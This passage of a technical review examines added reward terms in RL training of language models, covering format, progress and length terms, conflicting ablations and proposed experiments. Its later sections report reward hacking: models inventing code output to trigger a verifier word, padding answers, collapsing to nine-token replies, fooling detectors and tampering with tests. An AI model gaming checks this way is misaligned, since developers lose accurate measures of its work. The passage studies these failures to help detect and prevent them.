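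A format reward can therefore work because of the takeover effect. *GDPO*'s own method normalises each reward separately before combining them, so that a large correctness reward doesn't outweigh the format reward. This method raised correct formatting to 80.7% and average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

Whether the division helps also depends on how reliable the added score is. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when a trained model supplied noisy scores, because the division magnified meaningless differences between them. Removing it made little difference when the reward was sparse and accurate. A format check is accurate, so amplifying its score is less risky than amplifying a trained model's score for reasoning quality.

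Another way to prevent the takeover effect is to discard groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, as DAPO does. The filter must be based on correctness alone, because an added term makes the total rewards differ within these groups. Wang found that skipping the all-wrong groups only partly solved the problem in the agent experiments.

### Rewarding progress towards the answer

The most natural potential for reasoning is the model's chance of success. Developers estimate it by stopping a response partway, having the model finish it several times, and measuring the fraction of attempts that succeed. A step that raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.6 earns 0.3, and a step that lowers it earns a negative reward. If the final potential is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, these rewards add up to R − Φ(s₀) over a whole response, where R is the correctness reward and Φ(s₀) is the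 chance of success at the start. Since Φ(s₀) is constant for a given question, rewarding progress doesn't change the goal, even though the final potential isn't always zero.

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, built a method on this idea but deliberately gave up the theorem's guarantee to save tokens. They give each segment of a response the credit

$$A_k = R + \alpha\left[\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right]$$

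where α is 0.3 and γₖ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. A very short segment that raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.7 earns almost 0.1 before weighting. A long one that achieves the same earns 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.03. If the chance is already 0.9 and a long segment leaves it there, the segment loses 0.09. The model therefore pays little for length while it is still struggling and more once it is likely to succeed.

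They trained three models and averaged the results over five maths tests. They also tested Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), an earlier method that rewards progress without penalising length:

| Starting model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
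| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE was more accurate than GRPO in all three cases and used 23% to 32% fewer tokens. But its reward combines credit for progress with a length penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which of these two terms improved accuracy. Many of the GRPO model's responses to hard questions ran to the 32,000-token limit, while SHAPE's rarely did, so some of the accuracy gain probably comes from finishing more often.

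Ai and colleagues also prove that, when α is below 0.5, every correct response gets a higher total reward than any wrong one. As the length example shows, this doesn't guarantee training will favour the most accurate method.

Ai and colleagues' explanation of MRT's weaker results is less convincing. MRT gives each segment R + α[R − Φ(sₖ)], so success earns a larger bonus when it starts from a point with low potential, Φ(sₖ). They argue that this teaches a model to lower its chance of success deliberately and then recover. But the bonus for recovering goes to the later segment. The segment that lowered the potential gets none of that bonus and makes a correct answer less likely. MRT's potential did fall more often late in training, as they report, but the formula as they give it doesn't explain why.

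Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested whether progress rewards are worth the extra tokens they require. They cut each response at five points and generated four continuations from each cut. The part of the rewards' update that GRPO couldn't get by reweighting whole responses pointed in a similar direction to an independent estimate of how to improve accuracy, with an average cosine similarity of 0.84. When the researchers shuffled the rewards within each response, the similarity fell to about zero.

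After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was 1.5 points more accurate with the progress reward than without it. But the continuations used 91% of all the tokens generated. With equal tokens, plain GRPO could make 584 updates and the progress reward only 50, and the ranking reversed:

| Continuations per cut | Gap to plain GRPO at equal tokens | Gap at equal training time |
|---|---|---|
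| 4 | −14.3 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

A progress reward that is consistent with the original goal can still damage the model if its weight is too high. In a separate experiment with equal numbers of updates, a progress reward with a low weight scored within 3 points of plain GRPO. With a high weight, it scored 12.4 points worse, even though its updates still pointed in the right direction. The model's entropy also rose sharply, and the model moved much further from its starting point.

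These are the most careful experiments on progress rewards so far. The whole study included 1,668 training runs, and the researchers fixed their plans in advance. The main limitation is that responses were at most 768 tokens. Finding the step that went wrong could help much more in a response of 10,000 tokens.

SHAPE also estimates progress with far less computation, by making the model answer immediately in at most 16 tokens. Using eight segments per response instead of one increased training computation by 17%. *PGPO* (2026), a method for agents that act over several turns, avoids extra continuations by estimating potentials from states that recur within a group. But Ai and colleagues didn't compare SHAPE with GRPO using equal training computation, so their results don't contradict those of Singh and colleagues.

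SHAPE's ablations also leave out the version closest to the theorem, in which γₖ is fixed at 1. Comparing that version with the full method and plain GRPO, all on long responses and with the same computing budget, would show how much of SHAPE's gain comes from rewarding progress and how much from penalising length.

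## Why removing the same term helps one run and hurts another

Developers who remove the same kind of added reward often get opposite results. Most of these ablations compare a single pair of runs on one model, so each result also depends on conditions the experiment didn't vary.

### Two format rewards

In *STVG-R1*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts video, to find when a described event happens in a clip and which person or object is involved. Software first puts a red number on each object. The model writes its reasoning inside one pair of tags, then gives an object number and a time range inside a second pair. It earns up to 1 point for overlap with the correct time range, 1 for the right object and 1 for using the tags.

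When the researchers removed the format point, the training curves barely changed. They say this is because the model already used the tags. That explanation fits GRPO, where a point that every response earns cancels out. They show only the curves for this test, not final accuracy.

Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found in *Atlas* that removing a format reward did real damage. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to send each question to a suitable model-tool pair, such as a coding model with a Python interpreter. The trained model can make several calls per question, and each call must contain exactly the model's name, two @ signs, the tool's name, a colon and the input, in that order. The reward combines correctness, a format term and a deduction of 0.15 for choosing a poor model.

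Without the format term, average accuracy over ten tests fell from 59.4% to 53.3%, and accuracy fell on every test. These are six of them:

| Test | Questions | With format term | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 43.3 | 33.3 |
| AMC, competition maths | 40 | 67.5 | 55.0 |
| HumanEval, programming | 164 | 85.4 | 78.0 |
| MBPP, programming | 974 | 81.8 | 75.4 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | 1,200 | 44.1 | 41.6 |
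| LogiQA2, logic | 1,572 | 62.7 | 58.2 |

The largest drops came on the smallest tests, where ten points can mean three questions. The MBPP result is more convincing, since 6.4 points is about 62 questions. Even without the format term, the model kept nearly three quarters of the full gain over the 36.4% it scored before training, so it must have learned much of the required syntax from the rest of the reward.

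Set beside these, the strict format penalty in SimpleRL-Zoo had the opposite effect to Atlas's, since adding it made Llama-3.1-8B's training collapse.

### One length penalty in two recipes

The DAPO and JustRL ablations conflict more directly, because they tested nearly the same penalty. JustRL took the penalty, training problems and verifier from DAPO, so those can't explain the difference.

| | DAPO | JustRL |
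|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-32B, a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled model |
| Penalty begins | 16,384 tokens | About 11,000 tokens |
| Penalty reaches its maximum | 20,480 tokens | About 15,000 tokens |
| Truncated responses before the penalty was added | Left out of the update | Counted as wrong |
| AIME 2024 without the penalty | 38 | 55 |
| AIME 2024 with the penalty | 41 | 50 |

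How each run treats truncated responses may matter most. Before the DAPO team added the penalty, responses that ran past the limit went unpunished, so the penalty created a new incentive to finish. JustRL already discouraged such responses, so the penalty only made that pressure start earlier. Both results could therefore be correct. This is an inference from the two recipes, since neither team tried the penalty with the other's treatment of truncated responses.

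### The same limit with different optimisers

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that developers blame length penalties for damage caused by the optimiser, the part of a training recipe that turns rewards into model updates. They applied the simplest length penalty, a score of 0 for any response over 4,000 tokens, to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose responses on AIME 2024 averaged 13,241 tokens. At the start of training, for nearly half of the questions, all 16 responses scored 0, mostly because they exceeded the limit.

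They kept the limit fixed and changed the optimiser in stages. With plain GRPO, responses got shorter but accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. They attribute this to truncation, which makes each group's standard deviation an unreliable divisor. If one response in 16 finishes correctly, its advantage is +3.87; if two do, each gets +2.65. A small chance difference in response length can therefore change the size of the update considerably.

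Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch reduced this problem. Accuracy still fell at first, but it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended roughly three points above plain GRPO's at a similar length. The researchers then loosened the upper clipping bound, which kept previously clipped tokens in the update and stopped entropy from collapsing. These tokens were only about 1% of the total, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning.

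The last change was dynamic sampling. Without it, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. With all three changes, the model scored 55.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.4% before training, and used 3,230 tokens per response.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried three more elaborate length penalties with the improved optimiser. These balanced accuracy and length differently, but none was clearly better than the simple limit. This is good evidence that whether a length penalty looks harmful can depend on the optimiser.

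"Harmless" here means that the model kept the accuracy it started with. The smaller DLER model was trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as JustRL, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.8% to 34.4%. JustRL reached 52.6% with a correctness reward and a much looser limit. The runs also differ in their data, optimiser and amount of training, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the tight limit. But a penalised model can match its starting model and still fall well short of what a correctness reward alone would have achieved. Researchers who use different baselines can therefore disagree about whether the same penalty is harmless.

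Differences in the optimiser don't explain why DAPO and JustRL disagree, because when DAPO added its penalty, both recipes used a looser clipping bound and normalised rewards by each group's standard deviation, and neither used dynamic sampling. JustRL's entropy still halved under the penalty, so a looser bound isn't always enough to protect exploration.

### Which conditions explain the results

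How often the model already used the required layout best explains the format results. The cancellation in GRPO is a mathematical fact, and STVG-R1's matching curves are the expected result. Extending this explanation to Atlas is an inference, because neither team varied format compliance while keeping everything else fixed. The inference is reasonable because Atlas's calls follow a pattern invented for the project, which the model had probably never seen.

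The consequences of a formatting mistake probably matter too. Both projects need output that a program can read, so that requirement alone can't explain the difference. But the program in STVG-R1 reads one answer at the end, while the one in Atlas reads each call along the way, and a malformed call can deprive the model of information it needs for the next step. Suppose a question needs four calls and one bad call ruins the attempt. A model that gets each call right 95% of the time would get all four right 81% of the time, but at 80% per call, that falls to 41%. Wu, Zhai and colleagues attribute their result to broken calls, but the ablation reports only accuracy, not how many calls were malformed.

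Whether a format term is a bonus or a penalty doesn't predict whether it helps. Atlas and SimpleRL-Zoo both penalise bad layout, yet Atlas's penalty improved accuracy. SimpleRL-Zoo's penalty could rank a correct answer below a wrong one, which is probably the more important difference. This should rarely happen in Atlas, because a malformed call seldom leads to a correct answer. PrAg-PO's success with simple format bonuses fits this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

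The token limit can change whether a technique for handling length helps, as experiments with masking truncated responses have shown. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in the comparison subtitled *Tricks or Traps?*, also found that masking made responses shorter at a limit of 8,000 tokens and longer at 20,000. There is less direct evidence that the limit changes whether penalties help. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that tightening the limit from 16,000 tokens to 4,000 raised the variance of the advantages from 0.29 to 0.40, but they measured this before training, so it doesn't show how accuracy would change.

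The starting model also changes the effect of some techniques. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 in the same framework. A looser clipping bound helped the post-trained versions, but it made little difference to the base versions' entropy and sometimes lowered their accuracy. The study didn't test length penalties or format rewards, so applying this finding to reward terms is an inference.

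The effect of a length penalty may depend on the starting model. Base models usually begin with short responses, so DAPO's penalty probably affected few of them early on. JustRL's distilled model wrote long responses from the start, so the penalty would have applied to more of them. But not every length term hurts a distilled model, since GR3 beat plain GRPO with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

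Rewards for intermediate progress seem to matter less when the starting model already succeeds fairly often. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *STRONGER-MAS*, trained pairs of Qwen3-8B agents in which one writes code to solve a puzzle and the other checks the result and chooses the moves. They compared a reward that included hints of progress, such as distance to the goal, with a reward for solving the puzzle:

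| Task | Before training | Outcome-only reward | With progress rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 72% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Finding a route across a grid | 71% | 89% | 93% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 16% | 93% | 96% |

Removing the progress rewards lowered performance by at most four points. Even on Sokoban, the untrained pair solved enough puzzles for an outcome-only reward to have something to reinforce. The study didn't include a task that the agents never solved, where the difference should be much larger if the no-signal argument is right.

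Two experiments show that the length of a run can change the conclusion drawn from it. In JustRL, the runs with and without the penalty separated only after about 2,000 steps. The DLER run with batch-wide division looked like a failure for its first 100 steps and then began to recover. JustRL's first 2,000 steps used about 4.1 million responses, more than the 3.7 million used for updates in DLER's whole 450-step run, so a side effect that developed as slowly as JustRL's might not have appeared in DLER at all.

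Chance could also explain some of the disagreement. DAPO's gain is about one AIME question, and JustRL's penalty run has no repeats. The evidence from Atlas is stronger, because its full model's HumanEval score had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points over three runs, far less than the 7.4-point fall. But Wu, Zhai and colleagues report no such spread for the run without the format term, and one unlucky training run could lower all ten scores.

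### What developers kept in late 2025 and 2026

Length control was common in small reasoning models by late 2025. He and colleagues compare nine earlier recipes, published between January and October of that year, and mark seven as using it. They probably count growing token limits as well as length penalties, because they describe the DeepScaleR recipe as training with limits of 8,000, 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens and mention no penalty. They report that ProRL-V2's developers introduced a scheduled length penalty after seeing response lengths drift. The comparison has no column for format rewards.

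Later recipes vary widely in what they add to correctness:

| Recipe | Added terms kept | Terms reduced, rejected or left out | Reasons the developers gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Length penalty and language reward | Length penalty reduced in the Speciale variant | To explore extended reasoning |
| JustRL | None | Length penalty | It lowered accuracy and reduced exploration |
| DLER | Hard length limit | More elaborate length penalties | They brought no clear advantage and took longer to train |
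| STRONGER-MAS | Progress rewards | None | They speed up learning |
| Ring-Zero | Format reward | Reward for structured work, in the largest model | A strict format stopped garbled endings; the largest model structured its work unaided |
| Apriel-Reasoner | Length penalty | Penalty weakened on hard problems | Hard problems can need longer reasoning |
| Atlas | Format term and penalty for poor model choice | None | Valid calls hold the process together; the penalty improves efficiency |
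| STVG-R1 | Format reward | A more gradual reward for locating the object | The format makes the model write out its reasoning; the gradual reward didn't improve results |
| Physics-R1 | None | Five-part reward | The model could gain credit without better physics |

Several of these recipes come from research projects that set out to test a reward, so they are not a representative sample. But they show that developers sometimes keep a term even when an ablation finds little use for it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues kept their format reward, which takes almost no compute and might help if the model started omitting the tags. Wu, Zhai and colleagues call their model-choice penalty optional, although removing it lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points.

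Nearly all the reward terms that developers kept are simple rules. Atlas's model-choice penalty is a partial exception, because GPT-4o helped decide which model was best for two of Atlas's three training sets.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The length results from DAPO and JustRL suggest an interaction, meaning that the effect of the penalty depends on some other condition. If Δ is the change in accuracy when developers add the penalty, the difference between the two projects is

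$$\Delta_{\text{JustRL}} - \Delta_{\text{DAPO}} = (50 - 55) - (41 - 38) = -8$$

Eight points is a large difference, but nobody can assign it to the starting model, because the projects also differ in model size, length limit and treatment of truncated responses. A factorial experiment would separate these conditions by running every combination of them:

| Condition | First setting | Second setting |
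|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made from it |
| Length limit | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| Truncated responses | Left out of the update | Counted as wrong |
| Length penalty | None | Over the last fifth of the limit |

This gives 16 combinations, or 48 runs with three random seeds each. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of two points, an estimate like the one above, based on four single runs, would have a standard error of four points. The factorial design uses all 48 runs to estimate each interaction between two conditions, which reduces the standard error to about 1.2 points. An eight-point interaction would then be easy to detect. Adding DLER's optimiser as a fifth condition would double the number of runs.

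Each run would need to continue past the point where JustRL's curves separated, and the final test would need a token limit high enough for every model to finish its answers. JustRL's main run took about 11,500 GPU-hours, so 48 runs of half that length would take roughly 276,000 GPU-hours, even with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This cost probably explains why most published ablations compare only one pair of runs.

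A separate experiment on format could need much less compute, because the damage in SimpleRL-Zoo appeared early. It would vary whether the model already knows the layout, whether a format mistake affects later steps, and which format term the reward includes (none, a small bonus or a strict penalty). With three seeds per condition, that makes 36 runs. If prior compliance and broken later steps explain the published results, the bonus should help most when the layout is new and mistakes carry forward, and should have almost no effect when the model already complies. The strict penalty should cause collapse mainly when the layout is new and the verifier can still recognise correct answers that break the rule.

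## Whether added terms give the model more to exploit

An added term can also do harm if a model learns to earn its points without doing what the developers wanted. Critics of added rewards think every extra term gives the model another opportunity to do this, and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* claims that a simple correctness reward gives it none. Both positions depend on which flaws in a reward a model can learn to exploit.

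### Random errors and exploitable ones

A random error doesn't depend on what a response contains. If a faulty verifier reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.2. Correct answers still earn more, so training usually works, but more slowly. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant and collapsed at 30% in the same study.

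An exploitable error depends on something the model can choose to write. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds by building errors into a verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these perfectly, so the researchers could follow true accuracy while the model trained on a faulty reward. Before training, the models solved 21% and 16% of the sums. Afterwards, they solved these percentages:

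| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

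When the trigger word was "python", the models began writing code they couldn't run and making up its output. These responses earned full credit, so training reinforced them and the models stopped solving the sums. When the trigger word was "Certainly", Qwen opened with it and then mostly did sound arithmetic. But once nearly every response earned the reward, right and wrong answers scored the same and accuracy stalled.

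To find out what separates a stall from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model already wrote it and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. They call the second measure conditional advantage. For a phrase t that appears in n responses, it is

$$C(t) = \frac{A^*_1 + A^*_2 + \dots + A^*_n}{n}$$

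where A*₁ to A*ₙ are the advantages those responses would get from a perfect verifier. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

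A common phrase ruins the model if it accompanies wrong answers, but only stalls it if it accompanies right ones. A rarer phrase that accompanies wrong answers tends to disappear, because genuine successes steer the model away from it. Gupta and Joshi summarise the damage as conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues give no such formula, and these four phrases don't fit one.

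Conditional advantage also doesn't measure how much reward a trigger earns, since every trigger in those runs earned the full reward. In a separate test, the researchers made the "python" rule apply only some of the time. At 80%, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the rule, and both trained almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

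A short calculation suggests why. Suppose responses with the trigger are right with probability a, and the trigger pays with probability p when they are wrong. Their average reward is

$$a + p(1-a)$$

For "python", a is close to zero, so the average reward is about p. A model that works out the sums gets an average reward equal to its accuracy, which can never exceed the trigger's reward if p is 1 but does so above 50% accuracy if p is 0.5. The models started at around 20% accuracy, so at p = 0.5 the trigger earned more at first, and working out the sums presumably overtook it before the trigger could spread. An exploitable error is therefore most dangerous when it earns more reward than honest work and the model already triggers it often. The rule did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training.

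The verifier's error rate before training does not predict this danger well. Egashira and colleagues found that models did worse when the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer than when it accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at the start.

### What changes when the reward is an addition

In these experiments, responses with a trigger earned full credit for correctness even when the answer was wrong, so the "Certainly" rule removed the correctness signal. Most auxiliary terms instead add points to the correctness reward, so a correct answer still earns more than a wrong one even if every response gets a tag bonus.

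A tag check also offers a small, fixed reward, so the model has nothing more to gain from it after passing. A learned judge scores on a continuous scale, and the model may keep finding wording that scores slightly higher.

Some simple rules are easier to exploit than a tag check. One of Egashira and colleagues' verifiers rejected any response that a language-detection program classified as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, but OLMo fooled the detector by inserting repetitive English words. A model could use the same trick on a language consistency reward that relied on such a detector.

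Length is harder to exploit when responses must fall within a specific range. In most runs where the verifier accepted any response in such a range, it never rewarded more than 30% of wrong answers. The models exploited the rule more when the range was near 300 tokens, about where their responses settled anyway. Ordinary length terms don't require such precision because they reward changing length in one direction. The repetition that Yeo and colleagues saw under their cosine reward shows how easily a model can do that.

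### Learned judges of reasoning

The *VeriGate* experiments show how badly a process reward model can fail when it replaces the correctness check. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with several rewards, using a 7-billion-parameter process reward model as the judge. In one version, the judge's step scores, multiplied together, were the whole reward. In others, a gate let the judge's scores count only when every answer in a group was wrong. Final accuracy was:

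| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 71.11 | 39.80 | 15.10 |
| Judge only, one score per response | 31.16 | 14.20 | 3.61 |
| Judge only, separate credit for each step | 67.70 | 34.00 | 7.23 |
| Correctness, with one judge score in all-wrong groups | 71.00 | 39.60 | 25.30 |
| Correctness, with step credit in all-wrong groups | 72.10 | 41.60 | 27.71 |

The drop from 71.11% to 31.16% is the difference between two training runs, not the change during one. On a set of hard problems, the judge's score rose quickly during training while correctness barely changed. Wrong responses that scored well tended to be longer and have more steps and stock phrases than those that scored badly.

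Process reward models don't always do this much damage. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the judge-only run scored 92.00% on GSM8K, compared with 92.33% for the correctness-only run. Judge-only training with Math-Shepherd, a weaker judge, gave 36.2% on MATH500, compared with 14.2% for the stronger judge. A judge that is more accurate on ordinary solutions may still be easier to exploit.

How the scores entered the reward also mattered a lot. Giving separate credit for each step recovered most of the lost accuracy on GSM8K. The gate recovered nearly all of it, because correctness alone decided the update whenever at least one answer in the group was right. The gated runs also support the idea that added rewards help by providing a signal when every answer in a group is wrong, but most of their advantage over correctness alone came on AMC, a small test.

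Rephrasing responses is another way to test what a judge rewards. *Reward Under Attack* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) trained a model against a process reward model with GRPO and found that 43% of the reward gain vanished once the responses were rephrased. If the rephrasing preserved the mathematics, at least that much of the gain came from wording. The other 57% isn't necessarily better reasoning, since habits such as writing more steps can survive rephrasing.

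### The nine-token collapse

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) report a collapse that is harder to attribute to one term. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a given benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model also gained or lost half a point for its use of reasoning tags and another half point for whether it labelled its answer, so a correct prediction always scored higher than a wrong one.

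Late in training, after about 23,000 steps, the responses suddenly grew very long and the reward fell. They then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the required format and an answer, and the reward returned to its previous level. Mule and colleagues call this a clear case of reward hacking.

The format term did not prevent the collapse, because it rewarded the tags whether or not they contained any reasoning. It gave well-formed responses the same reward whatever their length, but it may still have hastened the shift to short answers while responses were running too long. A response that hit the 3,600-token limit without an answer could score as low as −4, while a wrong guess in the correct format scored −2. With the answer term alone, both would have scored −3.

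The answer term seems more to blame, because it didn't reward the model for reasoning on a task that apparently didn't need it. Fine-tuning the same model to give only the label produced 77.1% accuracy, compared with 71.35% for the best model that still wrote coherent reasoning. Yu and colleagues saw a similar collapse without a format reward: a Llama model trained on futoshiki puzzles came to write only a placeholder as its reasoning. A run without the format term would settle the question, but Mule and colleagues don't report one.

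They first tried to fix this with another added term, a penalty for responses shorter than 600 characters, but the model exploited that too by repeating three or four sentences before giving its prediction. Fine-tuning on 170 explanations from research papers before reinforcement learning worked better, and the model then wrote coherent reasoning. But when Dr. GRPO replaced DAPO as the training method, the fine-tuned model drifted towards superficial reasons, such as calling an idea "more recent" when neither description gave a date.

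### Gaming a correctness reward

Models can also exploit a reward that has no added terms. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks where a model must work out a rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier checked only whether the answer labeled each train correctly. Models trained this way learned to list the trains and their labels without finding a rule. Gupta and Joshi report that one model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks, and that in a controlled training run, true performance began to fall behind the reward after about 250 steps.

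An imperfect verifier doesn't always lead to exploitation. The standard tests for MBPP's programming tasks accept some programs that stricter tests reject. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), as Gupta and Joshi summarise it, these false passes raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and the model didn't learn to seek them out over 800 steps. A likely reason is that each task's tests have different gaps, so no single trick works across many tasks.

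A model that can alter the test program has a general way to cheat. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments with Countdown-Code, an environment that allows this, two of eight models learned to tamper with the tests, and their true performance stalled. In another set of runs, they first fine-tuned six models on examples of which only 1.2% contained tampering. Two of these models began to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

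Some correctness rewards use a language model to judge whether an answer is right, so the model being trained can exploit them as it can a process reward model. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. In another study, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

The claim that correctness rewards can't be gamed is strongest for maths questions with a definite answer and a rule-based verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers such verifiers accept are correct. There are still gaps. One maths verifier accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, but that error would be hard to exploit as a general strategy.

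A rule-based verifier still can't detect how the model reached its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models difficult problems in maths, physics and chemistry, and used a panel of language models to look for answers reached by guessing, searching or fitting a remembered formula. The panel flagged 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers and 44.1% of GPT-4.1's, the lowest and highest rates among the models. Across all answers, the rate was 2.2% on easy problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

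These figures depend heavily on what counts as a valid method. One problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. A model took the sixth root to estimate their size, then tested nearby numbers until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut, yet the matching product proves that the answer is right. The panel also wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions that experts had labelled as sound and missed 39% of those labelled as shortcuts. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but given these errors, that would be true only if more than about 30% of solutions used shortcuts.

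The study tested finished models, so it doesn't show that outcome-only training caused the shortcuts. It does show how many doubtful solutions a correctness reward would score the same as sound ones. This may not matter if developers want only the answer, but if they want a derivation that would carry over to other problems, an outcome-only reward doesn't check for one, and a reward that also checks the reasoning might.

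### Checks that can only withhold credit

The logic tasks had a gap of this kind, and the researchers closed it by testing each answer on a second version of the task with the same logical structure. A real rule still passes this stricter check, but a list of labels for particular trains fails. Training with the check eliminated the shortcut.

The check is safer than a bonus because passing it adds no reward by itself, so a model can't gain by passing it with a wrong answer. The trace reward that Zhu and colleagues used has the same advantage, since it adds credit only when the answer is right.

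A check that withholds credit can wrongly reject good answers, but this usually does less harm. When Egashira and colleagues rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, both models learned to avoid the mark and lost half a point or less. But when they instead rejected correct answers without the mark, OLMo lost almost nine points.

The risk of an added term therefore depends largely on what a model can earn from it while getting the answer wrong:

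| Added term | What a wrong answer can earn | Exploitation observed |
|---|---|---|
| Tag check | A small, fixed bonus | Tags with no reasoning |
| Minimum length | Freedom from a penalty | Repeated sentences |
| Process reward model as the whole reward | Up to the full reward | Long, formulaic wrong solutions |
| Process reward model in all-wrong groups only | Credit only when no answer is right | Much less than with the judge alone |
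| Structural check on correct answers | Nothing | None reported |

Developers can also make a learned judge harder to fool. Gupta and Joshi describe a team that fine-tuned a judge to reject the phrases known to fool it. This cut the average number of wrongly accepted responses in training from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses seen before. But a new search found phrases that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

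### Telling which term is at fault

Developers can look for some faults before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, or feeding it many unusual outputs to see which wrong ones it accepts. Fuzzing can reveal, for example, that a code verifier treats printed text as proof that a program works. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest also measuring how often the model produces each trigger before this training starts, and how often its answer is correct when it does.

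During training, the most useful measurement is a trusted score that has no influence on the reward. Every 50 steps or so, developers can check a sample of responses with a slower, more reliable method and plot the result beside the correctness reward and each added term. With 400 responses and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, small enough to reveal a serious gap. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tracked two such scores in simple grid-world games. Reinforcement learning raised the reward the agents could see, but the hidden score, which measured what the designers wanted, did not improve and sometimes fell.

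To tell whether the added term or the verifier is causing the problem, developers also need a second run without the term. If the term's score rises while trusted accuracy stalls, and accuracy keeps improving in the run without it, the term is the cause. If the correctness reward rises in both runs while trusted accuracy falls, the cause is the verifier. In the forecasting study, tracking accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, because the reward recovered after the collapse. The developers would also need to track response length and reasoning quality, and check whether responses also shrank to a few tokens in a run with only the answer term.

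For a learned judge, a second judge can serve as a rough trusted score. In the *VeriGate* experiments, responses from a judge-only model averaged 0.51 with the judge used in training but only 0.03 with Math-Shepherd, while responses from the gated model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. But two judges can make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges were so similar that together the nine were worth about two independent judges.

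Developers who have a trusted score can also use it in training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) audits some responses and uses the resulting correctness labels to adjust the training update, which reduced hacking and improved correctness in simple one-step decision problems. Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect verifier at regular intervals. Using it every tenth step rescued most of the runs that would have stalled, but the "python" runs still collapsed unless they used it every second step.
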